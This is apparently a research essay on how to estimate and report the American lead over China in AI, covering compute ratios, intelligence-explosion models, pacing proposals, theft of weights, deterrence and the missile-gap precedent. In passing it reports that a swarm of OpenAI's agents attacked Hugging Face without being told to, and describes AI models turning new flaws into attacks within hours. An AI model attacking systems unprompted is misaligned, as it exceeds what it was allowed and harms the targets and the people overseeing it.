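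This evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, an intelligence agency that had used the model to break into foreign networks would not announce it, and access gained in those months could outlast the lead. Second, defenders have to act quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model needed hours instead of weeks to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack, so an organisation that takes a month to install patches is now much more exposed. Still, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and the models started with a foothold inside them, so success there does not show that a model could take down a well-defended country.

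### A lead that speeds up research

The third possibility is that AI helps to build better AI, so that a lead feeds on itself. More chips let a developer run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack of the research group Forethought estimates that the leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute over its Chinese counterpart amounts to research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models are equally good. The figure is less than 3.5 because some of the extra research duplicates other work or has to wait for it. It is almost exactly what a square-root rule gives:

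research speed ∝ compute^0.5, so √3.5 ≈ 1.87

The exponent is the uncertain part. With 0.3, the advantage in speed would be 1.5-fold, and with 0.7 it would be 2.4-fold.

A leader working 1.9 times as fast would gain almost 11 months on its rival every year, measured at the rival's pace. The observed gap has not grown that fast. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. Either copying has offset much of the advantage, or until recently AI did too little of the research for the chips to matter this much.

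More compute also lets a country run more AI workers outside research, even if its models are no better. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the number of "AI employees" an economy can have depends directly on its computing resources. At Parrack's national compute ratio of nine to one, the United States would have about nine times as many AI workers of equal quality as China. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China put half of its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

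Such numbers assume that a country can find useful work for that many AI workers. Parrack suggests assigning several of them to defend against each Chinese attacker. That would help more where defenders can divide up the search for flaws than where an attacker needs only one flaw they all missed.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A fixed advantage in research speed is useful, but a self-sustaining acceleration would have a far larger effect. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, whether that acceleration happens depends on r, the returns to software research. If r is above 1, each round of progress makes the next one faster, even with no new chips, but if r is below 1, the initial boost fades.

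Tadepalli argues in the paper on efficiency and capability that one number is not enough, because AI has to improve in two ways at once and neither can make up for the other. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

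The conditions can be stated as two ratios, both of which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = (decline of the human-only share of tasks / growth of research effort) × 1/(1 − σ)

The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which makes the last factor about 2.6. The decline in the human-only share comes from growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, counting only the growth due to better software.

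The central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Capability therefore seems to be growing fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. Research effort, measured by staff numbers, has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and Tadepalli's pooled estimate for efficiency growth is 2.5-fold. In the central case, lowering the efficiency returns by only 6% would prevent the acceleration from sustaining itself.

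Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% reflects the input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, most of it from before AI did much research, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful result is that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, while all the other inputs together account for 24%. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

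The growth rate of efficiency is also one of the largest sources of error in converting a lead to months. Tadepalli's model covers the efficiency of running AI systems, not training them, but researchers disagree about both for similar reasons. The efficiency returns would be 0.8 if efficiency doubled each year and 2.7 if it grew tenfold. Faster growth makes a given ratio of effective compute worth fewer months and a runaway lead more likely. An analyst who is unsure of the rate therefore can't assume that a lead of fewer months is less important.

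The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Estimates of how easily extra research labour can replace that compute range from not at all to quite easily, according to Tadepalli's summary of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The model also leaves out AI systems that judge which ideas to try better than any human, which would make an explosion more likely. And it covers only one developer, so it can't be used to predict what would happen between two rivals that copy each other.

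### Reasons to doubt a runaway lead

Adding a million AI researchers may not speed up research much. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and then test them. AI research has similar limits. Training runs contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results.

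Most models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell instead supposes that at any time a ceiling limits how much research can usefully happen in parallel, and that better technology raises this ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, an explosion happens as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

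Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge. But a lack of variety can also slow research. He suggests that quantum mechanics may have progressed faster with both Einstein and Bohr working on it than it would have with 100 copies of Einstein. Almost nobody has measured the point at which adding AI researchers stops helping. Trammell proposes finding it by giving growing numbers of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period.

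*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that new insights come strictly one after another, so adding agents doesn't produce them any faster. That seems too strong, because separate teams do sometimes find different things. But the distinction between adding copies and increasing speed is useful. At Greenblatt's rates, most of the extra labour from the illustrative lead comes from additional copies. If those copies added nothing to research, the leader's advantage would shrink from 3.0 times the labour to 1.2 times the speed, plus the gain in skill.

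New ideas become harder to find over time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. It concludes that automation could outweigh this effect, because chips to run AI researchers can be added much faster than people can be trained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees that AI researchers should suffer less from diminishing returns than humans, since the millionth copy is as able as the first. But it notes that some experiments, such as drug trials, are hard to speed up however much thinking goes into them.

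The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the link between AI's ability and its results more generally. He argues that many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while humans keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. The software companies' experience is a good reason not to treat a high share of automated tasks as a measure of progress. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where METR found an acceleration at Anthropic.

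### Adoption and defence

Armed forces and factories change slowly. They have to buy equipment, train people and test systems that may fail in dangerous ways, which makes Anthropic's "weeks, not years" plausible for hacking tools and much less so for anything that needs new hardware. A slow rollout does not by itself cancel a lead, however, because the rival has to go through it too. The time that the leader has a capability in use before its rival does is

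months alone = lead in months + rival's rollout time − leader's rollout time

If the leader is 5.9 months ahead and both sides take a year to roll out the capability, the leader still has sole use of it for 5.9 months. But if the leader needs 12 months, perhaps because of slow procurement, and the rival needs only 4, the rival puts the capability to use about two months before the leader.

Slow adoption gives the rival more warning. Once it knows what a model can do, it can prepare defences while the leader is still buying equipment, and it can often do so without matching the model. For example, a bank facing AI hackers can disconnect old systems and install security fixes faster. The lead then matters only until the rival is safe enough, which may be well before it catches up.

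### Small leads that decide and large leads that don't

The size of a lead says little about its importance unless one also knows which relationship applies:

| Relationship | When a small lead could be decisive | When a large lead could be worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | The contest rewards slight superiority, as when the better of two trading systems wins nearly every trade | Further ability adds little to the task |
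| Threshold | The threshold lies between the two sides, and the leader can exploit it before the rival crosses | Both sides are above it, or both below |
| Self-reinforcing | Progress accelerates and the rival cannot copy it | Returns are below 1, or both sides reach the limits of better software |

Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on how much effective compute the task requires. A developer with a lead of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about 26%, could be the only one able to break into a particular kind of system if the requirement falls between its effective compute and its rival's. A developer with a hundredfold lead could be no better off than its rival if the task needs a thousand times what either of them has. The hundredfold lead is easier to measure and would sound more alarming.

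Self-reinforcing progress can multiply the leader's advantage in effective compute even while the follower stays the same number of months behind. Forethought's model assumes that progress eventually slows as software approaches its limits, which would let the follower close the gap. By then, the leader might have used its lead in time to do something the follower could not undo.

The timing of a lead matters as much as its size. The AI Futures Project forecasts that 2027 and 2028 will be a crucial period for an intelligence explosion, and expects Chinese chipmakers to still be catching up then. If that period came in the 2030s instead, a large chip advantage in 2026 could be gone by then.

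Theft could end a lead at any time. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods behind them overnight. Stolen weights would remove most of the 0.83 orders of magnitude in a day. China would still have only a ninth of the chips to run them on, so its models would be as capable as the leader's but could do much less work.

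## Deciding and reporting when the lead may be revised

Suppose the leading American developer is considering a three-month pause in work on more capable models to concentrate on safety. In the illustrative estimate its lead was 5.9 months, so if that central figure is right, it would still be almost three months ahead when it resumed. But the 80% interval ran from 1.2 to 10.6 months. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 5% chance that the developer has no lead now, and a 22% chance that its lead is under three months, in which case it would resume from behind.

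| Time the leader loses | Central lead afterwards | Chance that the rival is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 months | 5% |
| One month | 4.9 months | 9% |
| Six weeks | 4.5 months | 11% |
| Three months | 2.9 months | 22% |
| Six months | about zero | about 50% |

These figures rest on two pessimistic assumptions, that the leader makes no progress during the halt and that the rival advances at the leader's earlier pace. They also treat the errors as independent, which is optimistic. If the errors are partly correlated, the chance for a three-month halt rises to 29%.

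The three-month halt raises the risk of falling behind by about 17 percentage points. If the developer thought that being overtaken was exactly as bad as losing control of its own AI, the halt would have to reduce the risk of losing control by about the same amount to be worthwhile. If losing control were ten times as bad, a reduction of under two points would be enough. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a three-month halt would reduce that risk, so the developer faces this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty about its lead.

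The developer doesn't have to commit to the full three-month halt at the start. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro 99 days apart, so the developer would probably have at least one new Chinese model to test during a halt of that length. It could decide in advance to resume if that model came too close to its own, though this works only if the rival releases the models it has.

### The argument over slowing down

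According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, warning that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

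Amodei joined them in September because, he said, AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. By the end of November, Anthropic had started to slow down unilaterally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training Anthropic's next model.

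A six-week delay at one company reduces the United States' lead by much less than the table suggests. Post-training can continue during the delay, and a country's lead is that of its best developer, so the lead doesn't shrink if Anthropic pauses while OpenAI is level with it and carries on. The delay mostly hurts the company that pauses. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, Anthropic wants any full pause to be collective because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

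The national lead is at stake when all the leading American developers slow down together. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing the objection that America can't slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. Leavy (2026) puts the conclusion in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, supplies the missing premise by quoting Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. During the Cold War the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of them, but with AI that builds better AI, Brose says, a country that falls behind may never catch up.

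Brose's company sells AI-driven weapons, but the premise could still be right. It requires self-sustaining acceleration and a follower that can't copy, and the evidence for both is mixed. The premise also gives support to people who want to slow down, because self-sustaining acceleration is what they fear. Even if the premise is right, it doesn't follow that every slowdown would lose the lead. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a one-month slowdown by American developers would be safe because Chinese models are more than a month behind. This is roughly right on the illustrative numbers, where a one-month slowdown adds four percentage points to the chance of falling behind.

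Parrack makes the fullest case that the United States has room for more than this. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. With 3.5 times the research compute and equally good models and methods, the leading American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed using 29% of its research chips. Research speed rises more slowly than compute, so if the American lab used twice its rival's research compute, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and have 43% of its research chips left for safety and security. Parrack adds that sprinting also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

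The compute lead is more robust than the research lead, but its size is still uncertain. If the true ratio is 1.75, the low end of the range used earlier, the American lab needs 57% of its research chips to match its rival and cannot use twice as many as the rival. Parrack also has to answer the objection that China might pool its chips while America doesn't. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, pooling could let China match leading American training runs without matching America's total compute, but this will likely become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model may take millions of chips to train.

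tilmanr and Schaeffer, who would rather ask how the gap would change during a slowdown, want to deal with distillation first, because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively fixable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

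The follower's reliance on the leader's ideas protects the lead more in a long slowdown than in a short one. In Gan's model of catching up, with 80% of the follower's progress coming from the leader's ideas, a three-month halt shrinks a six-month lead to about 3.5 months, compared with 3 months if the follower didn't rely on the leader. The difference is small because the follower still has plenty of the leader's old work to learn from, so the halt barely slows it at first. Over a longer halt the effect is large, since closing the whole gap takes twice as long as it would without that reliance. To get much protection in a short slowdown, the leader would also have to cut off access to its existing work.

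The details of a policy matter as well. One option Lifland and colleagues suggest would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. A Chinese rival that had 1/3.5 of the American lab's chips and used half of them for research would then have almost three times as much compute for improving its models. Another option would let companies automate their research only with models at least nine months old. The illustrative estimate gives about an 80% chance that the American lead is shorter than nine months, in which case an unrestricted rival's researchers would have better AI assistants than the leader's. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative and want to move to international pacing as early as possible.

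Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A lead of about six months is too short for that, so the United States would first have to lengthen the lead, or China would have to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants to pursue talks with China while keeping export controls.

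If both sides halved their pace, neither would gain, because the leader would still have 6.8 times the follower's effective compute. That ratio would then amount to a lead of almost 12 months. The difficulty is verifying that both sides have slowed down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting gives little detail. Days earlier, the Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down.

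The remaining disagreement is partly about how many unknowns one can settle by assumption. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* lists five, including the speed of takeoff and China's catch-up time. If each has four possible values, there are 1,024 possible futures, and the claim that safety rules won't lose the race holds in only some of them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends preparing for pacing now, despite uncertainty about whether its benefits outweigh its downsides. That seems sensible, because little is lost by preparing if the lead turns out to be too short to use.

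### Theft

All of these calculations assume the lead changes gradually, but theft could shrink it suddenly. If China stole the leader's methods, the illustrative lead would immediately fall from 5.9 months to 3.8 months, the part that comes from compute. If it stole the leader's best weights, only the difference in chips would remain. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China is about six months behind before it steals an American model and about two months behind some time afterwards.

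*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, treats theft and distillation as one campaign, but they affect an estimate of the lead differently. Distillation shows up in the follower's models, so an observed lag already includes its effect but not that of a future theft of weights.

Parrack argues that American labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state, and that slowing down would give them time to do so. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is. If there is a 30% chance that China steals the best weights in the coming year, and a three-month halt spent on security would cut that to 10%, the halt lowers the chance of losing the lead through theft or misjudgement from about 34% to about 30%. If the chance of theft without the halt is only 20%, the halt raises the chance of losing the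 lead from about 24% to about 30%. These probabilities of theft are invented, and no public evidence is good enough to replace them.

### What a rival might do

A state that expects to fall irrecoverably behind may prefer to act while it still can. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why bargaining may fail to prevent this. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future power, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it has that power. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if both would be better off with a deal. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* applies the idea to AI. If China thought that the United States was about to build an AI that would give it a decisive advantage, it might try to hinder the American project or, in the extreme case, attack. The article also points out that a country can win such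 a race and still be worse off than if it had never started.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. This deterrence works only if each side knows roughly how far the other has got. Because estimates of the lead have such wide error bars, a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

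Uncertainty can also discourage a state from attacking. A government knows that an attack would bring losses but can only guess at the danger it faces, so if it doubts its estimate, it has a reason to wait for better information. It may also doubt that an attack would work, since the other side can keep copies of its model weights in many places. The nuclear precedent is somewhat reassuring. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. The Soviet Union responded to it by building its own bomb, with the help of spies, rather than by attacking.

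Which effect is stronger depends on where the rival's fear begins. Suppose it shares the illustrative estimate but is more or less sure of it:

| Rival's 80% interval for the lead | Chance that the lead exceeds 3 months | Chance that it exceeds 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 8.2 months | 94% | under 0.1% |
| 1.2 to 10.6 months | 78% | 5% |
| −3.5 to 15.2 months | 65% | 20% |

Uncertainty reassures a rival that thinks a three-month lead would be fatal, because the lead might be smaller than it looks, but it alarms a rival that fears only a lead of more than a year. A government that would act on a 10% chance of a lead that long would not act if given the middle interval but would act if given the widest one, even though its best guess is the same in both cases.

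Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because it expects safety talks to go best when the American advantage is large. Bauschard asks how China would react to such an overwhelming advantage. A large lead could make China more willing to negotiate, but past some point it could make China more willing to act. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows where that point is, and officials within it may disagree.

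### The missile gap

The best-documented case of a lead misjudged under secrecy is the American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American officials feared it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 such missiles by about 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about missile production. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up American missile programmes.

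By then the United States had begun to photograph the Soviet Union from satellites. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers from 50–100 to 10–25. The true number was probably even smaller, and the United States was ahead. *If the US slows down AI research won't China just get there* cites the missile gap and an earlier "bomber gap" as evidence that the United States tends to overrate its competitors.

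In 1958, analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet industry could build, with little evidence of how many it had built. Analysts who estimate effective compute from chip counts use much the same method. Interests also mattered in both cases. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did.

The comparison with the missile gap fails in other ways. Anyone can test a Chinese model within days of its release, while nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile. Publicly released models therefore rule out an error as large as that of 1958, at least for the past gap. However, satellites could settle the missile question because launchers are large and stationary. Satellites can count data centres, but they can't detect an efficient training method. AI developers can also copy a rival's model by training on its answers,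 and the Soviet Union had no similar way to copy American missiles. The 1958 error overestimated the rival, but an AI estimate can also underestimate one. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1 surprised people who had underrated Chinese developers.

In October 1961 an American official publicly corrected the mistake, announcing that the United States was far ahead. Many historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

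### How to report a lead

A reader can use an estimate of an AI lead if its author does five things:

1. Say which lead it is. That means the two sides (countries or developers), the quantity (compute, effective compute or released models), the direction in time and the date. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. A commenter on Abu Baker's post dates the same model by its score of 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which an American model first exceeded exactly six months before K3.1 Pro's release. Both figures can be right.
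2. Give an interval with its probability, and the chance that there is no lead. "About six months" and "about six months, with a one in twenty chance of none" lead to different decisions.
3. Show every input with its own range, so that a reader who disagrees with the growth rate of efficiency can put in another one.
4. List what nobody outside has observed, such as unreleased models, secret methods, smuggled chips and undetected theft.
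5. Name the events that would force a revision, and a date for reviewing the estimate if none of them happens.

For the illustrative estimate, the result might read:

> The leading American developer is 5.9 months ahead of the leading Chinese one in effective compute, looking backward from December 2026 (80% interval 1.2 to 10.6 months; 5% chance of no lead). We assume that the American developer has 3.5 times the compute, 1.5 times the efficiency and a 1.3-fold advantage in post-training, and that effective compute grows 50-fold a year. To calculate the interval, we treated the errors as independent and left out uncertainty about that growth. We have not seen either side's unreleased models or secret methods. We also assume that nobody has stolen the leader's weights.

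The list of events is more useful if it includes their likely effect:

| Event | Effect on the illustrative lead |
|---|---|
| China pools its chips and the compute ratio falls to 1.4 | Falls to 3.1 months |
| China obtains all of the leader's methods | Falls to 3.8 months |
| China steals the leader's best weights | No gap between the best models; the gap in chips remains |
| One side alone finds a method worth a factor of ten | Rises to 13 months, or the follower moves about a month ahead |
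| New evidence shows that efficiency grows threefold a year instead of tenfold | Rises to 8.5 months |
| A benchmark index changes its tests | None, but observed lags need recalculating |

The last of these happened in the autumn of 2026. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests to its index at the end of October, and K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place in the world to 12th. 祁 thinks the new tests may have exposed a gap that the old ones missed. Newer American models also explain part of the fall, so an analyst should score the same set of models on both versions of the index before changing the estimate.
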